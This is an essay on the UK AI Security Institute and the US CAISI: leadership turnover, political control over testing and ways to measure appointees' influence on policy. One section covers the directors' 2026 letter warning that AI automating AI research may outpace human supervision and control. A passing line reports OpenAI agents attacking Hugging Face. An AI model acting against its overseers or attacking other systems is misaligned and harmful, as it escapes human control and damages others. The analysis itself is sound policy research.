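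Critics worry that the White House will politicise the centre's work, and that findings will be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the appointments of Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, show the administration treating model safety as a matter of national security. In his view, that approach calls for secrecy and executive discretion and makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities.

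Both views can be right, because influence over a decision differs from independence in reporting a result. CAISI's staff could gain a say in what the White House does while losing the freedom to publish a finding that embarrasses it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a better-informed superior relies less on her experts' judgement. Since reporting lines also carry information upwards, the staff might end up with more access but less real authority than before. Having two superiors could instead increase their real authority if neither supervises closely. But Cairncross was in a dispute with Bessent that summer over the government's response to AI, according to Axios, and testers who report to one side may find that the other ignores them.

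The arrangement is too recent to show which effect is stronger. If White House officials began to change or delay decisions after seeing CAISI's results, that would suggest influence, especially if they departed from their earlier plans. CAISI would look less independent if those officials chose which models it tested or could block a report. It had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August, but that alone doesn't show who wanted it to stop.

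AISI has also moved towards the centre of government, and its move was announced publicly. The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet now houses both AISI and the AI Taskforce, whose remit is to transform public services and promote growth. The announcement does not put AISI under the taskforce. If AISI's leaders turn out to report to the people in charge of spreading AI through the public sector, they may find it harder to publish an awkward test result, but they would also be better placed to stop a department from adopting an unsafe system.

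## Whether the appointee and the post outlast a change of government

AISI moved into the Prime Minister's department in July 2026, the month Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. A new leader can close what a predecessor set up, keep it as it is, or keep it and replace the people in charge, and that choice is evidence of what the earlier appointments were worth. But saying that AI safety "survived" a change of government could mean four things.

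The appointee outlasts a change of government if they still work for the government afterwards, and the post does if someone still holds a job with the same duties. The unit outlasts the change if the organisation carries on, even under another name or in another department. The programme does if its work continues, such as testing models before their release.

Any of the four can end while others continue. Henry de Zoete left government in July 2024, but AISI, which he had helped to create, stayed open. CAISI still had a director's post in the summer of 2026, but it had stopped publishing its test results. The programme matters most for a claim about influence, because a new minister could keep all of a researcher's tests after dismissing her, or cancel them while she stayed in her post.

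### What staying is evidence of

If a rival party takes power and keeps an appointee, it probably finds that person useful. This counts against the suspicion that the job was a favour to the old government's friends. The evidence is stronger the more easily the new government could have removed the appointee.

In a hypothetical example, a new government keeps 95 per cent of the career officials it finds useful and 90 per cent of the others, because employment rules protect both groups. A useful official is 1.06 times as likely to stay as one of the others, so staying is almost no evidence of usefulness. The same government keeps 30 per cent of the personal advisers it finds useful and 3 per cent of the others, so a useful adviser is ten times as likely to stay as one of the others.

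Career protection is one of several things that can make an appointee look valued. A researcher who signed a two-year contract six months before an election can stay for another eighteen months without anyone deciding to keep her. A small technical unit may last because new ministers haven't noticed it or have given it a different purpose. A minister who dislikes a researcher's views may keep him because nobody else can run the tests, in which case he is useful to the new government only for his expertise. The best evidence against most of these explanations is a dated decision by the new government, such as a reappointment or a renewed contract that it could easily have refused.

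In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) used personnel records covering millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011 and found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. They also found suggestive evidence that some lower-level officials stayed longer in the hope of filling the vacancies. A departure soon after an election therefore needs no special explanation. Those who stay are more likely to agree with the new government or to expect promotion under it, so they are not a random sample.

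Estimates of how long government units last depend heavily on how the researcher counts. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that 148 of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. Comparing two dates misses any organisation that opened and closed in between. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed agencies created after 1946 and modelled the hazard of termination, meaning the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. He found that 62 per cent had ended and that political turnover was one of the main causes. By that standard, outlasting a change of party is real evidence that a new AI institute is durable.

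AISI may outlast a change of government without doing good work. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied British executive agencies, which carry out a department's work at some distance from ministers. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed. AISI is not an executive agency, but if ministers treat it similarly, its survival is weak evidence of its quality, and a change of minister may put it at risk even when the same party stays in power.

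### Britain under three Prime Ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the taskforce that became AISI in 2023, then lost the election of 4 July 2024 to Starmer's Labour Party. Of the people most closely involved, only de Zoete left at once. Ian Hogarth stayed as chair and Oliver Ilott as director. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had come from Google DeepMind, and Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, also stayed.

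Of these four cases, Hogarth's is the best evidence that a rival party valued an appointee. Sunak's government had brought him in from outside the civil service, and Labour could probably have found another chair without much trouble, but he still held the post in February 2025, when Labour renamed the institute. The other three cases are weaker evidence because Ilott and Burnikell were career officials who would normally serve the next government, and Irving had skills that Labour would have struggled to replace.

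The government announced at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its main programme continued, with a Labour government paying for much the same work that a Conservative one had started. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described staff in May 2026 getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax and reporting weaknesses to the companies concerned. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and released its findings six days after the company announced the model.

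AISI's leadership next changed in autumn 2025, without a change of Prime Minister. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced Ilott. Ilott had been promoted to interim director general for AI at the science department, AISI's parent at the time, so someone who recorded only his departure from AISI would mistake a promotion for a loss. Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he had been Chief AI Officer, according to the government's biography, *Adam Beaumont*.

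The handover from Starmer to Burnham in July 2026 was a weaker test than the one in 2024, because a Labour Prime Minister has less reason to undo another's work. But it disrupted the organisation more. AISI survived it but the science department did not, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. In August Beaumont returned to GCHQ and de Zoete became director. Beaumont had been interim director from the start, so his exit shows little about what Burnham's government thought of him.

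UKTN also presented Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, as someone joining the institute. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he had been head of safety in the original taskforce and had held leadership positions at AISI ever since, most recently as deputy director of its research unit. An analyst using the news report would record him as a new arrival in August 2026, although he had worked through both handovers. His status as a civil servant helps explain why he stayed, but not why he was promoted.

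De Zoete's return is better evidence that a rival party found him useful. He had worked only for Conservative-led governments. His exit in 2024 was no sign that Labour objected to him, since personal advisers normally leave with their Prime Minister. He then worked with the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School. Someone in a Labour government had to choose to bring him back, whereas an official can stay in place without anyone deciding to keep them.

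Labour could still have made that choice for several reasons. De Zoete knew the institute and had run a technology company, and Labour may have wanted his experience of government more than his views on AI. His return doesn't show that he had any effect on Labour's policy during the two years in between. But an analyst who stopped tracking him in July 2024, because he had lost his post along with his patron, would have stopped too early.

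De Zoete and Burnikell were both still in post on 30 November 2026, when AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter's web page still listed AISI as part of the science department. Official websites can lag behind a reorganisation by months, so a listing there is weak evidence that a person is still in post or that a body still belongs to the same department.

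A post can also outlast several holders. When Jade Leung stepped back as the Prime Minister's AI adviser for personal reasons in September 2026, the Cabinet Office promised a successor in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The American centre since January 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. By then Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and Insurance Journal noted that his plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was bright. Insurance Journal's account doesn't show that she was forced out, and many senior officials leave early in a new presidency.

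The unit stayed open, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that the unit would remain inside NIST but take on new work, including searching for backdoors (hidden means of access) in foreign AI systems. The earlier institute had aimed to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society groups. According to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), the new centre would instead be industry's main point of contact.

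Whether the unit survived this depends on how survival is defined. Kaufman counted an organisation as alive for as long as it remained a distinct body, even if its name and duties changed, so he would treat the institute and CAISI as one unit. If a unit instead ends when both its name and purpose change, the institute closed in June 2025 and CAISI, a new body, took over its staff.

One of its programmes lasted. Under Kelly, the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that it could test their models before release. In July 2026 Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* listed both companies among those working with CAISI, along with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new administration had rejected Biden's approach to AI but kept this part of it and extended it to more companies. This is good evidence that officials of both parties found such tests useful, though the new government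 valued them largely for national security.

Other work began to change under the old government. Oduro recalls that NIST's first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, included a proposal for a working group on society and technology. NIST later turned it into a group on safety and security. She sees this as an early sign of conflict between AI safety work and efforts to address bias and discrimination. An analyst has to allow for such shifts before blaming a change of mission on a new government.

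The end of publication in 2026 also came in the middle of a presidency. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 26 June Senator Budd's office (2026) sent a letter to the two White House officials involved with the centre, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. At least one senator was therefore asking questions in June, although the Associated Press dates the start of questions from Congress to August. CAISI continued to operate and test models, but outsiders could no longer see the results.

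By then Chris Fall was director. The Commerce Department had chosen him in April. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then, according to MeriTalk, spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research. He had both managed science and served under Trump, and the appointment alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, after three months in the post. Reuters reported that the department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios, for *Scoop*, that the appointment had always been temporary. In April the department had called Fall the "next Director", and its statement to reporters did not mention a fixed term. The official may be right, but Fall's letter of appointment would be better evidence than an explanation given when he left. The same official said Arvind Raman, NIST's director,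 had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman was sworn in only on 30 June, so the search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, and before Fall's exit was public.

Raman became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre still had none. That month Cairncross, one of the two White House officials involved in supervising the centre, lost his job as National Cyber Director. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton would fill in.

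Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. If it passed, closing CAISI would require another law, so its later survival would be weaker evidence that each new administration valued it.

### Collin Burns's four days

Before Fall, the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns. He had worked at OpenAI on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, and had been at Anthropic since December 2024. Of the people named to head either testing body, he had the clearest background in AI risk research.

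He was chosen during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

Reporters gave two accounts of what happened to Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, wrote in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, on 23 April that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to a note under the article, an earlier version had said Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests that he had already joined. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026),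 on Fall's resignation in July, repeated that Burns had still been onboarding.

The other account comes from Duncan, a Washington Post reporter who cited unnamed people. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays his report that Burns started work on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk's summary of the same report adds that he was asked to resign. Later articles mostly follow this version, and the Associated Press wrote that the director was "hired and then fired within days". If these articles all rely on the Post, they add little confirmation.

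The two accounts conflict less over timing than they seem to. New federal employees often have paperwork and security checks to finish after their first day, so Burns could have been both at work and in onboarding that week. The accounts disagree mainly about who made the decision and why. According to Mitchell, the department changed its own mind, for no stated reason, whereas the Post reports that the White House overruled the department because of Burns's former employer.

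The Post's account seems more likely, because it explains why a department would replace its own choice within days, and the department had an obvious motive to present the reversal as its own decision. But both the Post's account and Mitchell's depend on anonymous sources. The federal personnel form for Burns's appointment, if he got far enough to have one, would show when he started and whether he formally resigned. Showing who gave the order would require messages between the White House and the department.

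If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of his link to Anthropic. That is evidence of how the White House regarded one company during a dispute, but it doesn't show that it would reject any researcher concerned about catastrophic risk. Someone from Google with similar views might have kept the job. It is a separate question whether working at an AI company counts as a tie to the risk network.

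The veto also came after the department had chosen him. If Lutnick's officials knew about Anthropic, they must have thought that Burns's skills or other qualities outweighed the political risk. If they hadn't checked, the choice shows little about their attitude to the company. The Post reported that the White House acted because it "realised" where he had worked. That is a little odd, since his employment history was on LinkedIn, and it doesn't tell us whether the department was also unaware. Either way, one part of the government selected him and another probably rejected him, so it would be inaccurate to describe the case as the government simply trusting these researchers or shutting them out.

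If the White House had objected to Burns two weeks earlier, the department would probably have named Fall and few people would have heard of Burns. Lists of appointees leave out candidates who lost a post before it was announced, so a study that looks only at people in office will underestimate how much a controversial tie can hurt a candidate's chances.

His removal did not stop CAISI from working with Anthropic, his former employer. After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the company said that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell's July article. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, the centre was doing this work under a director with no known link to Anthropic.

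### Why these cases give no survival rate

Several directors have left, but press reports disagree on how many, which makes it hard to calculate how long directors last. In *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*, Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but named only Burns as an earlier one. The other may be Kelly, who had left 17 months before. MeriTalk called Fall the second director to resign in three months.

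Any calculation must also account for people who are still in post. Statisticians call these cases censored because the record stops before the event they are studying. The table lists the known heads of the two testing bodies, except anyone who ran the American one between Kelly and Burns.

| Head | Period in post | Approximate length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, US | February 2024 to February 2025 | 12 months | Left after a change of president |
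| Collin Burns, US | April 2026 | 4 days | Removed, or replaced while onboarding |
| Chris Fall, US | April to July 2026 | 3 months | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman, US, acting | July 2026 to at least November 2026 | Over 3 months | Still in post when last reported |
| Oliver Ilott, UK | November 2023 to autumn 2025 | Nearly 2 years | Promoted |
| Adam Beaumont, UK, interim | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | 11 months | Returned to GCHQ |
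| Henry de Zoete, UK | August 2026 to at least November 2026 | Over 3 months | Still in post when last reported |

If we leave out Raman and de Zoete, three of the other five heads stayed at least six months, or 60 per cent. If we count the two as having left in November, the share is three out of seven, or 43 per cent. Both methods are wrong, because the first ignores the months the two men have served and the second counts departures that did not happen.

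The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the chances of getting past each departure:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all departures up to time t

Here d is the number who leave at a given length of service and n is the number still in post just before it. Burns left first, when seven were in post, and Fall left next, when six were. The estimated share still in post at six months is therefore 6/7 × 5/6, or 71 per cent. Raman and de Zoete are included in n at both steps, then drop out of the calculation when the record ends, without counting as departures.

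The method handles censored cases correctly, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Five of the seven people remained after the first two departures, which gives an estimate of 71 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 29 to 96 per cent. If Mitchell is right that Burns never really took office, removing him raises the estimate to 83 per cent, a 12-point change that depends on one disputed week.

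The same rule applies to less senior appointees. If the last dated record of Hogarth as chair is from February 2025, he counts as in post until then, and the analyst shouldn't guess what happened afterwards. The estimator also assumes that people whose records stop are no more likely to have left than anyone else, which is false if officials who leave quietly tend to disappear from the record.

Even a larger table of this kind would not show whether appointees outlast a change of government. The governing party has changed only twice since these bodies opened, once in each country. Neither Burns, the head with the clearest background in AI risk research, nor Fall faced a change of government, because both started and left under the same president. Of the seven heads, only Ilott and Kelly were in charge when a rival party took over, and Ilott stayed while Kelly left. The four people who stayed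 at AISI in July 2024 are not four independent tests, because the same new ministers decided whether to keep the institute and its staff.

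## Outputs that can be traced from the appointee to policy

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. The next day the Prime Minister read parts of their letter aloud to MPs and announced a new cabinet committee on AI. Whether the two officials changed policy depends on what Burnham would have done that Monday without the letter.

### The chain of evidence

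A convincing case that an appointee influenced policy has five parts. The appointee's position was on record before the government took it up. The appointee produced a dated text or test, and a decision-maker received it. The decision then departed from the earlier plan, and no other cause would have been enough to produce that change.

The appointee's earlier position matters because an adviser may be Dahl's chameleon, who recommends whatever the minister already means to do. Ministers never see most of what their officials write, so an analyst should also look for a reply, a meeting note or a quotation showing that the advice was received. Analysts often skip the government's earlier plan, but they need a record of it, such as a draft, a budget line or a public statement, to show that the decision changed.

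Ruling out other causes is the hardest part. Suppose a minister reads a worrying test result in the same week that a newspaper exposes a scandal about the same AI system. If the scandal alone would have made her act, the test made no difference, however carefully she read it. If she would have ignored either one alone but acted on the two together, the tester had influence even though the test was not the only cause, because the minister would not have acted without the test.

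When the record doesn't link the appointee to the policy, the claim of influence depends on someone's account. The appointee may still have had influence, since a lot of advice is spoken.

### Three ways of measuring influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür compared three methods of measuring lobby groups' influence. These methods can also measure the influence of appointees, who try to change government policy from the inside.

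The method for filling in the chain above is process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews. It fails where a step left no record or where the people involved misremember it. It also has no natural scale, so a researcher may be able to show that an adviser mattered but not how much. Each case takes a lot of work, so conclusions tend to rest on a few decisions, often dramatic ones.

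Researchers who study attributed influence ask participants or observers who mattered. This is quick and can pick up conversations nobody wrote down, but it measures reputation. Advisers may exaggerate their role to impress a future employer, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Politicians also have their own reasons for giving credit. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes Burnham praising Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, for raising everyone's understanding of the issues. A Prime Minister has reason to praise a minister he promoted, and the remark doesn't show who briefed Narayan.

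Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each side wanted. For example, if a researcher wants testing rules with a strictness of 80 out of 100, the department had planned 40, and the final rules come out at 60, the outcome has moved 20 points towards her. An analyst can repeat this for dozens of decisions without relying on anyone's memory. But the method doesn't show how the change came about, so someone who was merely lucky looks powerful. It also needs a record of what the person wanted, which civil servants seldom publish. Even a recorded position may not be what the person wanted, since a negotiator may ask for 80 in the hope of getting 60.

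Dür recommended combining the methods because they have different weaknesses. A study of appointees could use preference attainment to find decisions that moved toward what the appointee wanted, then trace how each came about. It would be wise to trace some that moved the other way too, or the study will contain only successes.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts tests of a hypothesis by whether the hypothesis must pass to remain possible and whether passing is enough to confirm it. This gives four kinds of test, which the table applies to the claim that an adviser's paper made a minister change a rule.

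| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The minister praised the adviser that month |
| Hoop | Still possible, and rivals a little weaker | Ruled out | The minister's office had the paper before she decided |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A private note in which she gives the paper as her reason |
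| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A complete file of drafts with the reason for each change |

Real evidence is seldom this clear. A minister may cite a paper in a note because she expects someone to read the note later, even if the paper did not influence her. The strength of the evidence also depends on how precise the claim is. A quotation in a speech may be strong evidence (a "smoking gun") that a paper shaped the speech, but only weak evidence (a "straw in the wind") that it shaped the policy.

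### Copied wording

Shared wording is attractive evidence because a computer can search for it. John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for it in the US Congress, where most bills fail but parts of them turn up in bills that pass. They divided bills from the Congress of 2009–10 into sections and used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences, to compare them. The algorithm finds the stretches of two texts that line up best, adding points for matches and subtracting them for differences and gaps, so it can recognise edited passages. The researchers also had to separate shared policy from the routine legal phrases that many bills contain.

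They used the method on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, and traced parts of it to bills that never became law. Some of those bills had Republican sponsors, although no Republican voted for the final Act. Someone who looked only at the votes would have missed that contribution.

Comparing texts works well for bills because they are long, public and dated. It works less well for advice to ministers, which is usually short and private, and which officials rewrite. People who work on AI policy also share a vocabulary, so two texts may match because both borrowed from a third.

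An invented example shows how far a match should move an analyst. An adviser publishes a paper, and three months later the department issues a policy that repeats some of its sentences. Before comparing the wording, the analyst puts the probability that the adviser influenced the policy at 0.30. If she did, shared wording would appear with probability 0.8. If she didn't, it would still appear with probability 0.3, because officials borrow convenient phrases. By Bayes' rule:

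P(influence, given shared wording) = (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

The match raises the probability from 0.30 to only 0.53. Even a more distinctive match would be limited evidence of influence. If the policy repeated an arithmetic mistake found only in the paper, that would show officials had copied from it, but they could have pasted the paragraph into a policy that ministers had already settled.

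An earlier draft would be more useful if it predated the paper and contained a different rule. If the analyst had a 0.9 probability of finding such a draft where the adviser had influence and 0.2 where she did not, finding it would raise the probability that she had influence from 0.53 to about 0.84. This calculation assumes that the draft and the wording are independent evidence. Two newspaper articles that rely on the same official are not independent, so they would count only once.

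### A test result in a ministers' letter

A British case from April 2026 has most of the links between appointee and policy. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model and, as The New York Times reported, released its findings within a week of the model's announcement. On 15 April the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and a Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis, warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models could find software weaknesses, work that had "previously required rare expertise". The ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

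Two ministers therefore repeated the result of a test with a known date in a government letter, and named AISI as the source. But the letter advised companies and set no rule. Anthropic had already publicised what Mythos could do, so the ministers might well have written a similar letter without AISI. The institute added confirmation from someone other than the company selling the model. The letter is good evidence that ministers listened to AISI and used its work, but weaker evidence that the work changed a decision.

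### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell signed their four-page letter as AISI's directors. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They called it highly uncertain how far the trend would go, but concluded that if development continued as it was, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their statement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

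The business magazine Inc. Russia gives a fuller account of their evidence. They drew on three years of AISI research, data that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared, and outside research groups. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, compared with about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

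The directors saw a danger even in partial automation. When AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, a company has to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and the mistakes those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what the models can do. According to Inc. Russia, the directors also cautioned that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data and by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates.

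On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair other parliamentary committees, and read out several passages, including the conclusion with its hedge. 10 Downing Street's press release on his appearance, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair. It also committed him to putting AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact" at that year's summit. According to the release, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham followed up that evening with *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), which gives analysts a second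 dated text to compare with AISI's.

Someone inside AISI had voiced the institute's concern publicly six months before Burnham's announcement. In May, Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer and Starmer's AI adviser, told The New York Times that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology was moving compared with governments. Her remark is not evidence of de Zoete's own position.

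Burnham's position had changed. When he took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that in September he told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. By the end of November he was warning of a tipping point.

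The letter came before the announcements, and Burnham had certainly received it. His reading it aloud is about the strongest evidence there could be that it shaped what he told MPs. The claims about his decisions need to be assessed separately.

Work on the committee and the international agreement had probably begun before Sunday. A Prime Minister can create a cabinet committee quickly, but his officials normally have to settle its remit and members first, and one day is very short for that. By Monday Downing Street also had a name for the agreement and four principles to go in it. AISI may have helped with these plans, in which case the earlier meetings would matter more than the letter. If Downing Street asked for the letter after settling the plans, the letter served to justify a decision already taken.

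Britain would have led the G20 anyway, so the letter can only have affected what Burnham plans to do with the presidency. His plans match the letter most closely on technical standards. Inc. Russia reports that AISI intended to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. 10 Downing Street promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But De Zoete and Burnikell were describing their own institute's plans, and the idea could have originated in Downing Street.

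The letter could not have led to the £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, because the Budget that provided the money came before it.

### What else could have moved the Prime Minister

In the week before the hearing, a cyberattack took services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not established who was responsible for the DWP attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

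The attack is enough to explain the cybersecurity measures. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and the government promised an amendment to its cybersecurity bill committing it to consider whether the new rules should cover government services. He would very likely have done much of this without hearing from AISI. But the attack, in which people used AI tools to break into a benefits system, is no evidence that AI may soon build its own successors, so Burnham must have got that part of his warning from somewhere else.

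Burnham's view of self-improving AI could have come from the companies. On 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do. 10 Downing Street credited his view to conversations with both AISI and the laboratory leaders. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei had published an essay earlier that month calling for independent evaluators, testing and auditing, so Burnham's principle of independent checks has at least two possible sources. His planned call with OpenAI's Sam Altman can't have been a source, because it hadn't happened yet.

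That weekend, Burnham questioned two laboratory heads about the pace of AI the day before the date on AISI's letter, so the letter did not start his concern. The attack may have prompted it, or AISI's staff may have briefed him earlier in the week.

Public alarm had been growing for months. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, a letter on the UK Parliament website asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then wrote to Burnham asking for an international treaty on superintelligence, LBC reported. Jones had therefore proposed an international agreement to the Prime Minister more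 than two months before AISI's directors wrote.

In September, alarm alone had not led Burnham to announce a committee, and his answer in the Commons was mild. Doing nothing would have been harder after the DWP attack. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week, thought Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue". Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, credited both the attack and the letter. Both writers are informed observers, but these are cases of attributed influence, and neither cites a document from inside Downing Street.

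Most likely, the attack got Burnham's attention, the laboratory heads and AISI explained where the technology was going, and the letter gave him an official text to quote. The letter probably changed how he described the danger and may have brought the announcement forward. It is much less likely that the committee and the G20 plan depended on it. A Cabinet Office paper from the previous week could change that judgement considerably, because a plan without a committee would strengthen the case for the letter's influence, while a plan that already included one would leave almost no case for it.

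### Whose letter it was

Even if the letter changed a decision, it isn't obvious who deserves the credit. De Zoete and Burnikell signed it, but neither came to government from AI risk research. One way to divide the credit is to ask what Burnham would have received without each contributor in turn.

Under other directors, AISI would have had the same evidence and probably much the same worry. Those directors might have written more cautiously, or sent a routine briefing that nobody read out. De Zoete had advised a Prime Minister on AI before and may have known what kind of letter a Prime Minister can use. If so, his influence was real, but it came from his experience of Downing Street.

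The directors would have had less to report without the research staff. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links Burnham's remarks to AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five months. That result came from people who built and ran tests. The figures on automated research came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a well-read official could have compiled them without running any tests.

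If a think tank had sent Burnham the same four pages, he could hardly have presented them to MPs as the considered view of the British government's own experts. The institution behind the pages probably made the largest difference, which fits Laumann and Knoke's finding that organisations were the main actors in American energy and health policy.

The letter is therefore decent evidence that AISI can reach the Prime Minister and affect what he says. Crediting the risk network with that influence would require showing that its researchers shaped the passages Burnham used, and that equally qualified colleagues from elsewhere would have written something different. The signatures can't show this, but dated drafts might, and so might a comparison of the letter's wording with individual researchers' earlier publications.

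### Work that leaves no public trace

The public can discuss this letter only because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. A Prime Minister is more likely to ask for publication when he agrees with the advice, so published advice will look more successful than advice as a whole. AISI may have sent him other letters that he ignored.

Some of the institute's work is deliberately secret. It publishes research, but it also works with Britain's national security agencies to identify emerging threats, The New York Times reported. A researcher there could change a decision about a biological threat and be unable to mention it for decades, while another could have no effect and hint that their important work was classified. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases, so an analyst should record the output as "unobservable" rather than "none".

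Members of Parliament can ask questions that the public can't, although they too may have to wait. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that until that week nobody had confirmed its July request to meet the institute.

Much government writing is also published or delivered under someone else's name. Officials draft ministers' speeches and parliamentary answers, and Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser to President Biden, helped to shape the 2023 executive order on AI, which Biden signed. Comparing such a text with the drafter's earlier work can help if they had already published under their own name. Otherwise the evidence must come from the file's edit history or from colleagues' recollections, which raise the problems of attributed influence again.

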